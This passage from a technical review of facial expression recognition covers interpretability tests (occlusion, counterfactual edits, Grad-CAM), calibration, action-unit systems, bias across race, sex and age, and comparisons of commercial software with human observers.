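The two halves evidently contain much of the same information, since accuracy on either one is within six points of accuracy on the whole. This overlap also limits what covering part of the face can show, because a network that does well with the brows hidden may still depend on them when they are visible and use the mouth only when they are not. A large drop in accuracy is ambiguous too, because the network may have lost evidence it needed, or the covered picture may look unlike anything in its training data.

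### Changing one attribute

Researchers can also test a network by editing a face instead of covering part of it with a black rectangle. An image generator can produce two pictures of the same woman with the same smile, one with lipstick and one without. If the network's answer changes between the two pictures, the edit caused the change. Comparing real photographs of women with and without lipstick would be less conclusive, since the two groups might also differ in age, pose and lighting.

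The test's main weakness is that the generator learned from photographs with the same associations, such as the one between lipstick and smiling. When it removes the lipstick, it may also flatten the smile slightly, and the network would then be right to change its answer. People therefore have to check that the edited faces still show the original expression. The test also covers only the attributes that researchers thought to edit.

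*Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026) changes one action unit (a facial muscle movement) inside the network's representation of a face and checks whether the emotion label and the written explanation change as they should. Training with these interventions made the explanations more faithful to the system's own map of which units lead to which emotion. But the explanations matched the muscles that were actually active only when that map had been verified, so an explanation can describe the system's reasoning accurately and still be wrong about the face.

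### Blur, noise and low resolution

Damaging a picture does not change the person, expression or label, so any loss of accuracy comes from the damage. In *STAR-FER*, Wu, Gan and colleagues (2026) reduced the resolution of test faces by factors of two to eight. In their video set-up, a factor of eight corresponds to a face about 12 pixels across, as when someone stands far from a robot's camera. On FER+, the accuracy of ResNet-18, an ordinary network, fell from 85.68% at a factor of two to 72.54% at a factor of eight. Its macro-F1 fell further, from 75.72% to 58.13%, so recognition of the rarer emotions declined most.

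Wu and colleagues also built a system that sharpens selected parts of the face before classifying it, which gives a rough test of which parts matter. With the same classifier, sharpening only the eyes and mouth gave an average accuracy of 80.43% on RAF-DB, against 80.92% when the system chose the regions itself. Sharpening only the eyes and mouth was marginally better at the mildest reduction in resolution, but worse at the most severe (75.97% against 78.06%). Detail outside the eyes and mouth may therefore matter more when the picture is poor. However, the system also sharpened a larger area as resolution fell, so the size of the sharpened area, as well as its location, could explain the difference.

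Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, tested a wider range of damage to FER+ images, including noise, blur, a block over the centre of the face, changes in brightness and contrast, pixelation and compression, each at five strengths. At the greatest strength, a single network's accuracy fell from 85.1% to 60.8%.

These tests measure how easily image damage makes a network fail, not whether the network relies on a shortcut. A network that uses the creases around the eyes will fail on a blurred picture because the blur hides part of the expression, while one that relies on a dark background might be unaffected. Cameras also tend to produce several kinds of damage together, so a laboratory score for blur alone can overestimate accuracy on dim, distant and compressed video.

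### How Grad-CAM draws its maps

Saliency maps are the most common attempt to show what a network used. They colour the picture according to how much each area contributed to the answer. Grad-CAM, the best-known method, works from the last convolution layer, where each filter has produced a coarse grid of responses called a feature map. It first asks how strongly the score for the chosen emotion depends on each feature map:

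$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial x_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

Here $x_c$ is the score for emotion $c$, $A^k_{ij}$ is the response of filter $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, and $Z$ is the number of cells in the grid. The weight $\alpha_k$ is the average amount by which the score would change if the filter's responses rose slightly. The method then adds up the feature maps with these weights and sets negative totals to zero:

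$$\text{map}_{ij}=\max\left(0,\ \sum_k\alpha_k A^k_{ij}\right)$$

Suppose one filter responds with 3 at the mouth and 0 at the brow, and has a weight of 0.5 for "happy". A second filter responds with 0 at the mouth and 2 at the brow, and has a weight of −0.25. The map's value at the mouth is 1.5. Its value at the brow is −0.5, which is set to 0. The map shows a warm patch on the mouth when it is enlarged and laid over the photograph.

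The calculation takes little computing time and needs no change to the network, and papers often draw strong conclusions from it. *Facial Expression Recognition Using Residual Masking Network* (2026) shows maps for some FER-2013 test images, notes that the red areas are often near the mouth or eyes, and concludes that the network bases its decisions on those areas. *TrustSkin* (2025) similarly compares maps for sample faces of different skin tones, though it presents this as a qualitative check. *Bridging the gap in FER* (2025) is more systematic. It aligns the maps for all test images to a common face shape and averages them for each expression. Averaging avoids hand-picked examples, but a shortcut the network uses in one picture out of twenty would barely show in the average.

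Even a perfect heat map would show only which parts of the image the network relied on, not which features it used there. If the map highlights the mouth, the network could be responding to a smile or to lipstick.

### Maps that mislead

Belharbi, Pedersoli and colleagues (2024), in *Guided Interpretable Facial Expression Recognition via Spatial Action Unit Cues*, compared networks' attention maps with facial anatomy. For each emotion, they marked on the face the positions of the action units listed in a published codebook. They then averaged a network's feature maps at a late layer to get its attention map, and scored how well this map overlapped with the marked positions. A score of 1 means perfect agreement.

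APViT, the most accurate network they trained, scored 91.00% on RAF-DB, but its agreement with the chart was only 0.38, the lowest of the eleven methods. They retrained it with a penalty for attention that differed from the chart. Agreement rose to 0.85, while accuracy barely changed, at 91.03%.

Belharbi and colleagues take this as a gain in interpretability, but it could also mean that a developer can train a map to look right. The penalty acts on the average of the feature maps, so the individual maps can still carry information about lipstick or identity. The chart is also based on the emotion label rather than the muscles that moved in the particular photograph, so a high score means that attention resembles the textbook pattern for that emotion.

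A better way to test a map is to alter the image according to it and measure how the network's output changes. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) did this with 200 test images of hand signs. When the network saw only the region that Grad-CAM marked, its confidence fell by 54% on average. With Grad-CAM++, a later variant whose maps fit tightly around the fingers, it fell by 97%, so the sharper, more convincing maps had left out evidence that the network needed. Part of the difference must come from their smaller regions, which hide more of the image, but Grad-CAM also did better when the researchers removed or restored the image step by step. The paper also checked that the maps depend on what the network learned, because a method that produces much the same map for an untrained network is probably marking edges in the photograph. It remarks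 that many published saliency analyses fail this check.

Maps meant to show which parts of a face a network relied on may not help people predict its answers. In *Explaining Facial Expression Recognition*, Nahulanthran, Tian and colleagues (2025) asked 280 people to guess what an emotion network would answer for 28 faces, half of which it got wrong. Some people saw no explanation, some saw one of three common kinds of map, and others saw highlighted action units, a written list of them, or both. Guesses were significantly better than with no explanation only when people saw the written list, with or without the highlighting.

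The program that produced the lists took the network's emotion scores as part of its input. An answer of "disgust" from the network could therefore make "nose wrinkled" more likely to appear on the list, and a participant could guess "disgust" from that. The participants got better at predicting the network's answers, possibly without learning how it reached them.

### Whether the network knows when it is wrong

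A user who cannot see why a network gave an answer might still be able to rely on its confidence, which is the highest softmax probability. A network is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80 of every 100 faces it labels with 80% confidence.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error. It sorts the answers into groups, or bins, by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

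$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m-\text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

$M$ is the number of bins, $n_m$ is the number of faces in bin $m$, $N$ is the total number of faces, and $\text{acc}_m$ and $\text{conf}_m$ are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. Suppose a network labels 60 faces with 90% confidence and gets 48 (80%) right. It labels another 40 with 60% confidence and gets 24 (60%) right. The error is $0.6\times0.10+0.4\times0$, or 0.06.

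*Why Calibration Error is Wrong Given Model Uncertainty* (2021) cites a 2017 finding by Guo and colleagues that modern networks in general are poorly calibrated. According to Georgiou and colleagues, emotion researchers seldom report calibration error. The four video networks in the table above have errors between 0.09 and 0.16 on DFEW's official split. They are well calibrated on clips where the annotators agreed, but most overconfident on the clips with the most disagreement, where the error reaches 0.28. Wang and colleagues trained their own network on the annotators' full vote counts and got an overall error of 0.036, with an accuracy of 71.8%.

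Calibration is worse on damaged pictures. The network whose accuracy fell to 60.8% in Inoshita and Ueno's test had a calibration error of 0.269. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was still about 88%, slightly above its accuracy on clean pictures, so a user could not have told from the confidence that accuracy had fallen.

A simple remedy, temperature scaling, divides all the scores by a constant before softmax, which changes the confidence but not the answer. The bill reader's scores of 3, 2, 1 and five zeros gave "anger" 57%, but dividing them by 2 first gives it 32%. Temperature scaling brought the error on heavily damaged pictures down to 0.151. Averaging five separately trained networks brought it down to 0.170 and took five times as much computing.

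Inoshita and Ueno also used disagreement among the five networks as a warning that a picture was unlike the training data. This worked moderately well for noise, but worse than plain confidence for covered faces. It barely distinguished RAF-DB from FER+, since a RAF-DB face produced more disagreement than a FER+ face only 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Inoshita and Ueno call this desirable because RAF-DB is a mild change of source. But accuracy was about 71% on RAF-DB and 86% on FER+, so users would have wanted the warning. If much of that loss comes from different labelling habits, examining the picture could not have revealed it.

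Confidence is still useful for deciding when a network should not give an answer. Wang and colleagues' network was wrong on 28% of all DFEW clips. When it answered only the 80% of clips with the highest confidence, it was wrong on 21.5% of them, and a rule that also used predicted disagreement and picture quality lowered this to 19.4%. But calibration measures only how well a network's confidence matches its rate of agreement with the labels, so a network that relies on lipstick can be perfectly calibrated as long as lipstick continues to predict the label.

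### Detecting action units first

All of these tests probe the network from outside, because even someone who has the complete file can't read its inner workings. A vendor may also withhold the file. Georgiou and colleagues contrast end-to-end networks with modular systems based on the Facial Action Coding System, which divide the task into steps that a person can check.

Given a photograph of a man concentrating on a bill, a first program would report the action units, and a second would apply a rule to them, such as the one CK+ uses for anger. An examiner can check in the photograph whether the lips are tight, and can dispute the rule separately. If the system wrongly calls the man angry, the examiner can tell which step caused the error.

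The first step is usually also a deep network, and it makes many mistakes. On BP4D, a set of videos of 41 people reacting to staged activities, average F1 scores rose from 48.3% in 2016 to 64.7% in 2022, and Ning and colleagues reached 67.1%. Their network scored 90% for unit 12, the pulled-up lip corners of a smile, but 63% for the lowered brow, 55% for pressed lips and 53% for tightened lips. The CK+ rule for anger requires the last two. If a detector found each of them in 55% of the faces that show it, and missed them independently, it would find both in only 30% of the faces that show both, and a rule requiring both would miss most angry faces.

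A flexible second step can reduce this problem by using probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, but it cannot recover what the first step missed. The identity experiment suggests that the detectors can also rely on shortcuts.

### Must a readable system be less accurate?

The evidence on whether interpretable systems are less accurate depends on how much of the system has to be interpretable. In Belharbi and colleagues' experiments, all eleven methods became slightly more accurate on both RAF-DB and AffectNet after training with the anatomical chart, with gains of 0.6 to 3.4 points on AffectNet. Some of this may come from the extra tuning that the new penalty received, but there is no sign that the chart reduced accuracy. These networks still go from pixels to label in the ordinary way, and only their attention has become easier to interpret.

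Systems that reason through action units have so far lost some accuracy by doing so. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning* reports more faithful explanations but a modest loss of accuracy. The networks' earlier wins over hand-designed features are weaker evidence of a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, because features such as counts of edge directions are hardly easier to interpret than a network's.

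End-to-end networks are currently more accurate than readable systems, but the claim that readable systems must be less accurate goes too far. One likely cause of the gap is weak muscle detection. Another is that a system limited to muscle movements has fewer ways to learn the annotators' habits, so some of the accuracy it lacks may not have carried over to a different dataset.

### Does anatomical input improve transfer?

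This also suggests that networks given landmarks or action units should cope better with new datasets, since facial muscles work the same way in every photograph. *AUCH-Net* (2026), for example, uses action units in a network designed to learn a new dataset's expressions from a few examples. Georgiou and colleagues call the general claim an untested hypothesis. Each landmark ablation measures gains within a single dataset, and none of the cross-dataset results in their survey isolates the effect of anatomical input.

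The indirect evidence is not encouraging. POSTER++ and S2D both use landmarks, but they transferred from AffectNet to RAF-DB less well than the older ResNet-50. Those experiments also differed in other ways. Action-unit detectors have transfer problems too, and Georgiou and colleagues consider these more evident than in ordinary expression networks because action-unit datasets are smaller.

*Tracing Like a Clinician* (2026), a study of skull X-rays, shows what a proper test would look like. It trained three versions of a network to locate anatomical points, one with no anatomical guidance, one with guidance at random positions and one with correct guidance. On the validation images, all three had an error of about 1.0 millimetre. On held-out test images, the error was 1.94 millimetres without guidance, 2.24 with random guidance and 1.04 with correct guidance. The benefit of correct guidance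 therefore appeared only on the held-out images, and the random version ruled out the explanation that any extra input would have helped.

Finding a point on a jawbone is an anatomical task, so knowledge of anatomy could be expected to help there. Emotion labels also depend on annotators' habits, which better knowledge of the muscles would not reveal. The same three-way design would suit POSTER++. One version would be trained on RAF-DB with real landmarks, one with scrambled landmarks and one with no landmarks, and each would be tested on AffectNet and FER+.

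Even if such a test succeeded, it would support only the first of the two readable steps. A system can describe the bill reader's face correctly, show its rule and apply it without error, and still wrongly label him angry.

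## Accuracy across race, sex, age and culture

A network may work well for some people and badly for others, which its average accuracy doesn't show. Auditors look for such differences by comparing the network's answers for groups of people, usually by race, sex or age. The comparison is fair only if people in each group show the same expressions under similar conditions. For example, if the women in a test set smile more broadly than the men, a network will recognise their happiness more often even if it treats both sexes alike.

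### Equal accuracy with unequal errors

Suppose an auditor tests a network on 100 faces from each of two groups. In each group, 50 people are smiling, 40 are neutral and 10 are angry. The network correctly labels 48 smiling, 32 neutral and 8 angry faces in each group, and it calls the missed smiling and angry faces neutral. The results differ only in how it labels the other eight neutral faces. In group A it calls seven happy and one angry, and in group B it calls one happy and seven angry.

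| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 88% | 88% |
| Recall for anger | 80% | 80% |
| Neutral faces called angry | 1 of 40 (2.5%) | 7 of 40 (17.5%) |
| "Angry" answers that are right | 8 of 9 (89%) | 8 of 15 (53%) |

The software is seven times as likely to call a calm person angry if that person is in group B rather than group A. A security guard who relied on it would be wrong about nearly half of the people in group B whom it called angry.

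Some summary measures miss this. Xu, White and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Facial Expression Recognition*, compared groups by mean class recall. If $R_g$ is the mean class recall for group $g$ and $R_{\max}$ is the highest value for any group, their fairness score is

$$F=\min_g\frac{R_g}{R_{\max}}$$

The example above scores a perfect 100%, because recall is the same in both groups for every emotion. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Heritage*, proposed a stricter measure that also compares the kinds of error:

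$$\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{y=1}^{K}\sum_{z=1}^{K}\max_{a,b}\left|W^a_{yz}-W^b_{yz}\right|$$

Here $K$ is the number of emotions, and $W^a_{yz}$ is the share of group $a$'s faces with label $y$ that the network classifies as $z$. In the example, two of the nine label-and-answer pairs differ by 15 points and the others don't differ, so the measure is 3.3 points. It detects the problem, but the averaging makes it look minor. Listing the false alarms for each emotion and group is more informative.

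### Audits by race

Rhue, in *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (2018), ran portraits of 400 professional basketball players through two commercial services, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API. Face++ gave Black players anger scores twice as high, on average, as those it gave white players. Microsoft's contempt scores were three times as high for Black players as for white players, according to Rhue's article in The Conversation, *Emotion reading tech fails the racial bias test*.

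Rhue then compared players with similar smiles. The anger gap in Face++ remained, while the contempt gap in Microsoft's service disappeared as the smiles widened. This suggests that race affected Microsoft's scores mainly when the expression was ambiguous. The ratios may overstate the practical effect, since a contempt score can triple and still be tiny. The portraits are also limited to men in one profession.

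Xu and colleagues could test for differences on RAF-DB because it has labels for race, sex and age. They trained a ResNet-18 and tested it on 2,876 faces.

| Group | Test faces | Mean class recall |
|---|---|---|
| Caucasian | 2,225 | 74.7% |
| African-American | 204 | 76.3% |
| Asian | 447 | 67.8% |
| Male | 1,257 | 72.3% |
| Female | 1,619 | 74.1% |
| Aged 0–3 | 158 | 80.2% |
| Aged 4–19 | 471 | 61.1% |
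| Aged 20–39 | 1,654 | 74.9% |
| Aged 40–69 | 501 | 73.8% |
| Aged 70 or over | 92 | 60.8% |

Some of these figures are based on very few faces. The African-American group includes only five fearful faces, so classifying one more of them correctly would raise the group's mean class recall by about three points. The margin of error for that group is roughly ten points. For the difference between Asian and Caucasian faces, it is about seven points, which is as large as the difference itself. The small gap between men and women is well within the margin of error.

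Xu and colleagues found only small gaps in accuracy on an easier task with more data. They trained the same kind of network to tell smiling from unsmiling faces in CelebA, a large collection of celebrity photographs. On nearly 20,000 test faces, it correctly classified 93.6% of women's faces and 91.2% of men's, and 93.5% of faces labelled young and 91.0% of the rest.

Khan and Stinson (2025), in *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, tested two more recent networks, one trained on RAF-DB and one on AffectNet. They ran both on FairFace, which contains 108,000 faces that annotators had sorted by appearance into seven racial groups. From each network's predictions, they sampled up to 50 faces per emotion in each racial group, 2,650 in all, and checked by eye whether each person was smiling or neutral.

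The networks often gave a negative label (anger, sadness, contempt or disgust) to people who were smiling or neutral. Such people received 56% of the negative labels for faces seen as White and 84% for faces seen as Black. Smiling faces accounted for 23% of the negative labels for faces seen as White, 33% for Black, 35% for Indian, 36% for East Asian and 38% for Southeast Asian. Neutral faces accounted for 33% for White and 51% for Black.

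These percentages are shares of the faces labelled negative, so they depend on how many people in each group really looked negative. Suppose a network correctly labels 60% of negative faces and wrongly labels 5% of smiling faces as negative, whatever the person's race. In a group of 1,000 with 200 negative faces and 800 smiling ones, it gives 120 correct negative labels and 40 wrong ones, so 25% are wrong. If only 100 faces are negative and 900 are smiling, it gives 60 correct negative labels and 45 wrong ones, so 43% are wrong. Khan and Stinson's result could therefore come partly from different mixes of expressions in FairFace. Counting how many smiling faces the networks label negative in a sample from each group would show whether they make this error more often for some races.

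Vision-language models take in both pictures and text. Audits of their emotion labels by demographic group are much harder to find. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026) examines a large web collection of captioned pictures of the kind used to train such models. The software it uses to estimate each person's race is right for 93.7% of White faces but only 75.4% of others, and the network it uses to estimate emotion scores 66.4% on AffectNet. If that network labels smiling Black people as angry too often, the collection will seem to contain more angry Black people than it does.

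*Capacity of Generative AI to Interpret Human Emotions*, an early study of a general-purpose model, found that ChatGPT-4 made errors equally often on men's and women's eyes in the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test. The test has only 36 pictures, so it could reveal only a large difference.

### Older adults, children and faces that move atypically

On RAF-DB, mean class recall is 14 points lower for people aged 4 to 19 than for adults under 40, with a margin of error of about eight points. Recall is lower by a similar amount for people over 70, but that estimate is much less certain.

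*Bridging the gap in FER* tested the effect of age with more balanced data. The researchers trained three networks on AffectNet and tested them on laboratory photographs of children, adults under 60 and people aged 60 or over. ConvNeXt, the best of the three, had a macro-F1 of 78% for children, 84% for adults and 75% for older people. The networks often labelled neutral older faces as sad or angry, and sad older faces as disgusted. The researchers suggest that wrinkles and folds resemble the creases that these expressions produce on younger faces. With children, the networks made the opposite error, often labelling sad or angry faces as neutral.

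All the older faces came from one dataset, FACES, while the children and younger adults came from several. Some of the age gap may therefore reflect differences between datasets. FACES also contains younger adults, so comparing the age groups within it would avoid this problem. The paper cites an earlier study that tested four commercial systems on FACES alone and found that they too did worst on older people, especially on angry and neutral expressions.

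Little evidence exists on how accurately networks recognise emotion in faces that move atypically. For example, a woman whose facial muscles are stiff from Parkinson's disease may barely smile when she is amused. *Automated analysis of facial emotions in subjects with cognitive impairment* used a classifier that scored 63.3% on AffectNet and 90.1% on front-facing pictures from RaFD, a laboratory dataset. Its developers also checked performance by sex and skin tone. But neither dataset was collected from people with cognitive impairment, so the two scores do not measure the classifier's accuracy for them.

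### Missing groups and lopsided labels

A network may do worse on a group because its training set had too few members of that group, or because it learned to associate certain emotions with certain groups. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues (2024), in *Less can be more*, separated these causes by building deliberately biased training sets. They used software to estimate the sex of each person in AffectNet and drew sets of about 117,000 images with chosen shares of women and men. They trained a ResNet-50 on each set and compared recall for women and men on the same test faces.

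Leaving one sex out of the training set had a surprisingly small effect. Recall for women was on average six points lower than for men when the network trained only on men, and seven points higher when it trained only on women. The gap was larger for anger, where recall was 24 points lower for women than for men after training only on men.

Skewing the sex ratio within a single emotion did much more damage. When all the angry training faces were men and the other emotions stayed balanced, recall for angry women was 44 points lower than for angry men. When all the angry faces were women, it was 47 points higher. For neutral faces, the differences reached 69 and 76 points. In an all-male training set, sex does not vary, so it cannot help predict the label. If only the angry faces are all male, the network learns to treat looking like a woman as evidence against anger.

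Milder versions of this skew occur in the real datasets. AffectNet's training faces are almost evenly split by sex, but women are 28% of the angry faces and 60% of the happy ones. *Gender Stereotyping Impact in Facial Expression Recognition* (Dominguez-Catena, 2022) found the same pattern in FER+, where women are 36% of the angry faces and men are 39% of the happy ones. According to *Metrics for Dataset Demographic Bias* (2023), web datasets generally represent groups more evenly than laboratory datasets but link emotions to groups more strongly. Laboratory volunteers usually pose every emotion, which prevents such links.

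The skew can change a network's answer. In AffectNet's training data, 12.7% of men and 4.9% of women are labelled "angry". If an expression were eight times as common among angry faces as among the rest, a network that used both the expression and these shares would, by Bayes' rule, give a man with that expression a 54% probability of being angry and a woman 29%. It would label him angry but not her, and this would improve its accuracy on test faces with the same skew.

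The pattern for race in AffectNet is different. *Biased Heritage* counts 68% of the training faces as White and 7% as Black. But 8.8% of the faces in each group are labelled "angry", and 18.5% of White faces and 20% of Black faces are labelled with anger, disgust or sadness. This small difference is unlikely to explain a large racial gap in a network trained on AffectNet. The small number of Black faces and the way annotators read them are more likely causes.

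### Annotators who see the same smile differently

Annotators may give different labels to the same expression depending on who shows it. In *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition*, Chen and Joo (2021) tested this by using OpenFace, which detects action units, to select faces with raised cheeks and pulled-up lip corners, the two movements of a textbook smile. They then counted how many of these faces were labelled "happy".

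| Dataset | Men labelled happy | Women labelled happy |
|---|---|---|
| ExpW (web) | 80.1% | 87.0% |
| RAF-DB (web) | 80.8% | 90.5% |
| AffectNet (web) | 77.8% | 86.0% |
| CFD (laboratory) | 88.4% | 89.0% |
| KDEF (laboratory) | 83.8% | 77.1% |

The differences are statistically significant in the three web datasets but not in the laboratory ones, which are much smaller. The bias was reversed for anger, with men more likely than women to be labelled angry for the same muscle movements. Younger people were labelled happy more often than older people. Chen and Joo found no systematic bias by race, though most of the faces in these datasets are white.

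OpenFace could have caused the gap between the sexes even though it is about equally accurate for both, which they argue rules it out. Suppose 56% of women and 39% of men in a dataset are smiling, which are the shares of happy labels in AffectNet, and a detector classifies 89% of faces of each sex correctly. Of the faces it marks as smiling, 91% of the women but only 84% of the men would really be smiling. Unbiased annotators would then label seven points more of the marked women happy. Among AffectNet faces with pulled-up lip corners, the actual gap is eight points.

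Chen and Joo also allowed for the strength of each movement, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A psychology experiment they cite provides better evidence of annotator bias. Observers in it judged women's faces to be happier than men's when the smiles were equally strong. The size of the bias in the web datasets is still uncertain.

Studies have found conflicting effects of race on how observers perceive anger. *Masking our emotions* found that people wrongly saw anger in White actors more often than in Black ones, the opposite of what it had predicted. Earlier studies by other researchers, most of which had future teachers judge children's faces, found a bias against Black people. The direction of the bias may depend on the observers, the age of the people pictured and how clear the expressions are.

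If annotators are biased, an audit that uses their labels can miss the bias entirely. Suppose annotators see 100 women and 100 men with the same faint smile, and label 80 of the women and 60 of the men happy and the rest neutral. A network that copies these labels perfectly has 100% recall for both sexes, even though it labels the same smile happy more often on women. Xu and colleagues' nearly equal results for men and women on RAF-DB therefore cannot rule out this kind of bias.

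An audit can detect annotator bias by using an outside standard, such as expert action-unit coding or laboratory photographs of people asked to make particular expressions. Chen and Joo trained a network on ExpW and tested it on CFD photographs, in which 36.3% of the faces of each sex were happy. The network called 39.2% of the women happy and 33.4% of the men. They then changed some of ExpW's labels so that women and men with the same muscle movements were labelled happy equally often. A network trained on the new labels called 36.6% of the women happy and 36.0% of the men. This confirms that the training data caused the gap, but not that annotators did, because the changes also weakened the link between women and happiness in the data.

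### Tests across cultures

Race and culture are separate questions, since two people of the same race may have grown up with different habits of expression. Culture can affect a network's score because people in different countries may show an emotion less openly or with different movements, and because observers in different countries may label the same face differently.

*The cross-race effect in automatic facial expression recognition violates measurement invariance* (2023) tested a commercial and an open-source system, both developed in the West. Both recognised emotions more accurately on Western faces than on Eastern ones, and the problem was worst for older Eastern adults. Measurement invariance means that a tool works equally well in every group being compared. Without it, a researcher comparing emotional expression in Germany and Taiwan, for example, may mistake the software's errors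 for a cultural difference.

The paper argues that facial bone structure is unlikely to explain the gap. Male faces, like Caucasian ones, tend to have more prominent features, yet both systems were equally accurate for men and women. This argument is only indirect, because faces from different regions also differ in ways that men's and women's faces do not. The gap could come from unfamiliar faces in the test, different ways of posing an emotion, or different standards for choosing the pictures.

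A crossed experiment could separate these causes. Researchers would collect photographs in two countries and have observers from both countries label all of them. They would then train a network on the first country's photographs and its observers' labels, test it on the second country's photographs, and score it against each set of labels. If the network scored poorly against both sets, the main problem would be the faces or expressions, but if it scored poorly only against the labels from the second country's observers, the main problem would be labelling habits.

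### Correcting the gaps and what it costs

One correction is to give rare combinations of age and emotion more weight in training. In *Bridging the gap in FER*, each photograph's loss is multiplied by

$$w_{s,a}=\frac{N_{\min}}{N_{s,a}}$$

where $N_{s,a}$ is the number of training photographs with expression $s$ and age group $a$, and $N_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest such combination. If the dataset had 100 disgusted older people and 50,000 happy adults, each of the former would count fully and each of the latter would have a weight of 0.002. The researchers also tried two additions to this weighting. In one the network had to estimate the person's age as well as the expression, and in the other it received the age as an input. The table gives ConvNeXt's macro-F1, leaving out surprise.

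| Version of ConvNeXt | Children | Adults | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction for age | 78.1% | 84.5% | 75.3% |
| Age weighting | 77.0% | 85.2% | 81.4% |
| Age weighting, and estimating age | 78.6% | 84.0% | 79.4% |
| Age weighting, and age as an input | 78.5% | 84.6% | 79.8% |

Age weighting alone cut the gap between adults and older people from nine points to four, but lowered the score for children by about one point. The losses were larger for MobileNetV3, a much smaller network. Its score rose by three points for older people but fell by nearly three for adults and two for children.

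Xu and colleagues tried removing information about race, sex and age from the network's internal features, with an adversarial method like the one Ning and colleagues used for identity. Overall accuracy fell slightly, while mean class recall rose by about two points for men and hardly changed for women. The fairness score for combined groups of race and sex rose from 74.8% to 87.7%.

Most of that improvement came from lower recall in the highest-scoring group. Recall fell from 87.6% to 74.6% for African-American women, who had the highest score, and rose only from 65.6% to 69.0% for Asian women, who had the lowest. The correction also lowered recall for children under four from 80.2% to 65.0%. A ratio between groups can improve when a network gets worse for some people, so papers need to report each group's scores too. *Balancing the Scales* (2024), whose method also removes group information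 from a network's features, reports better accuracy and fairness on RAF-DB than Xu and colleagues.

Chen and Joo instead used action units to counter biased labels without changing them. During training, their method takes a face $i$, a face $j$ with the same smile movements and a face $k$ with different ones, and adds a penalty:

$$\max\left(0,\ \|f_i-f_j\|^2-\|f_i-f_k\|^2+\alpha\right)$$

Here $f$ is the network's internal description of a face and $\alpha$ is a chosen margin. The penalty pushes faces with the same movements closer together, even if one is a man labelled neutral and the other a woman labelled happy. In five training runs with a ResNet-50, the average gap between the shares of women and men called happy fell from 5.9 points to 0.6. The best of four general-purpose corrections lowered it to 2.9. The method depends on the action-unit detector, so it will pass on any mistakes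 the detector makes.

Correcting bias in the training data can improve accuracy. In *Biased Heritage*, Dominguez-Catena and colleagues trained 198 networks on AffectNet samples with different amounts of bias by race or sex. Networks trained on the most skewed samples were less fair and less accurate, with error rates up to five points higher than those trained on balanced samples. But the test faces were much less skewed than the training faces. On a test set as skewed as the training data, correcting the bias would probably lower the score.

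## Comparisons of commercial software and general-purpose AI models with human observers

A score of 60% may be poor on one set of faces and excellent on another, depending on how clearly the faces show the labelled emotion. Outside researchers therefore give the same faces to software and to people, and score both against the same reference. The people's score, called the human baseline, indicates how hard the faces are to classify, but it also depends on who the people are, whether they answer individually or as a group, and which answer the researchers count as right.

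### Pose, situation or majority vote

Suppose a photographer asks an actress to look afraid. Six of ten observers see surprise, four see fear, and the software labels the photo "surprise". If the correct answer is the emotion the photographer requested, the observers score 40% and the software is wrong, but if it is the observers' majority vote, they score 60% and the software is right.

Spontaneous expressions have no requested pose to serve as the correct answer, so researchers may label them by the situation that set them off. A student who laughs at a revolting film scene then counts as disgusted, and every observer who calls her happy is marked wrong. Other researchers ask the student what she felt.

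A majority vote slightly favours people when the same group supplies both the reference labels and the human score, because each person's vote helps decide which answer counts as correct. Comparing each person with the votes of the others removes this advantage.

### Eight products against fourteen people

*A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers* (Dupré, Krumhuber and colleagues, 2020) compared eight commercial products with 14 human observers on 937 short videos. In 467 of the videos, people acted out the six basic emotions on request. The other 470 showed students reacting to film and television scenes chosen to provoke emotions.

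The human observers were right 72.5% of the time, and the eight products averaged 53.9%. Emotient's Facet scored highest of the products, at 61.9%, followed by FaceReader at 57.3%. Microsoft's service scored 52.6%, Affectiva's Affdex 50.5% and the lowest product 48.4%. The best two products came close to the human observers on the posed videos, but most products did worse on the spontaneous ones.

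The labels of the spontaneous videos favoured the human observers. The collection's creators had chosen the emotional moments and labelled each emotion by their own judgement, and nobody had validated their choices. Accuracy therefore meant agreeing with how a few people read the faces, which other people are well placed to do. The emotions were also unevenly represented, with 196 happy videos and only three angry ones.

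Other details of the scoring favoured the products. Observers could answer "no/other emotion", which was never correct, while each product's highest score among the six emotions always counted as its answer. The human figure also seems to be an average of individual answers, since its margin of error of 0.76 points fits about 13,000 single answers and is too small for 937 group votes. The group's most common answers would probably have scored higher.

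The products gave a probability $p$ for each emotion in every frame. To get one answer per video, Dupré and colleagues converted each probability to odds, $p/(1-p)$, and added up the odds over the frames. One frame at 99% contributes 99, about as much as 25 frames at 80%, which contribute 4 each. A brief but confident mistake could therefore decide the answer. The researchers, not the vendors, chose this rule, and another might have given different scores.

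Earlier tests cited by Dupré and colleagues found much higher scores on posed photographs, including 97% for Facet, which beat human judges. Facet's accuracy fell to 63% on videos of people imitating real-life expressions. In another of these tests, CERT, the program from which Facet developed, recognised 89% of intense, stereotypical expressions, and people recognised 88%. On subtle expressions, people still recognised 79% but CERT only 21%, apparently because CERT, unlike people, needed the textbook pattern of movements.

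A related study by Krumhuber and colleagues, *Human and machine validation of 14 databases of dynamic facial expressions*, found that people were no more accurate than software. People recognised 65.1% of the expressions and the software 65.4%, but the study used only two clips for each emotion in each database, so the margin of error on the software's average is about nine percentage points. Both people and software did better on posed expressions than on spontaneous ones. The eight-product test's posed collection was among the four easiest databases and its spontaneous collection among the three hardest, though only the difference between the easiest and the hardest database was statistically significant.

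### FaceReader in 2026

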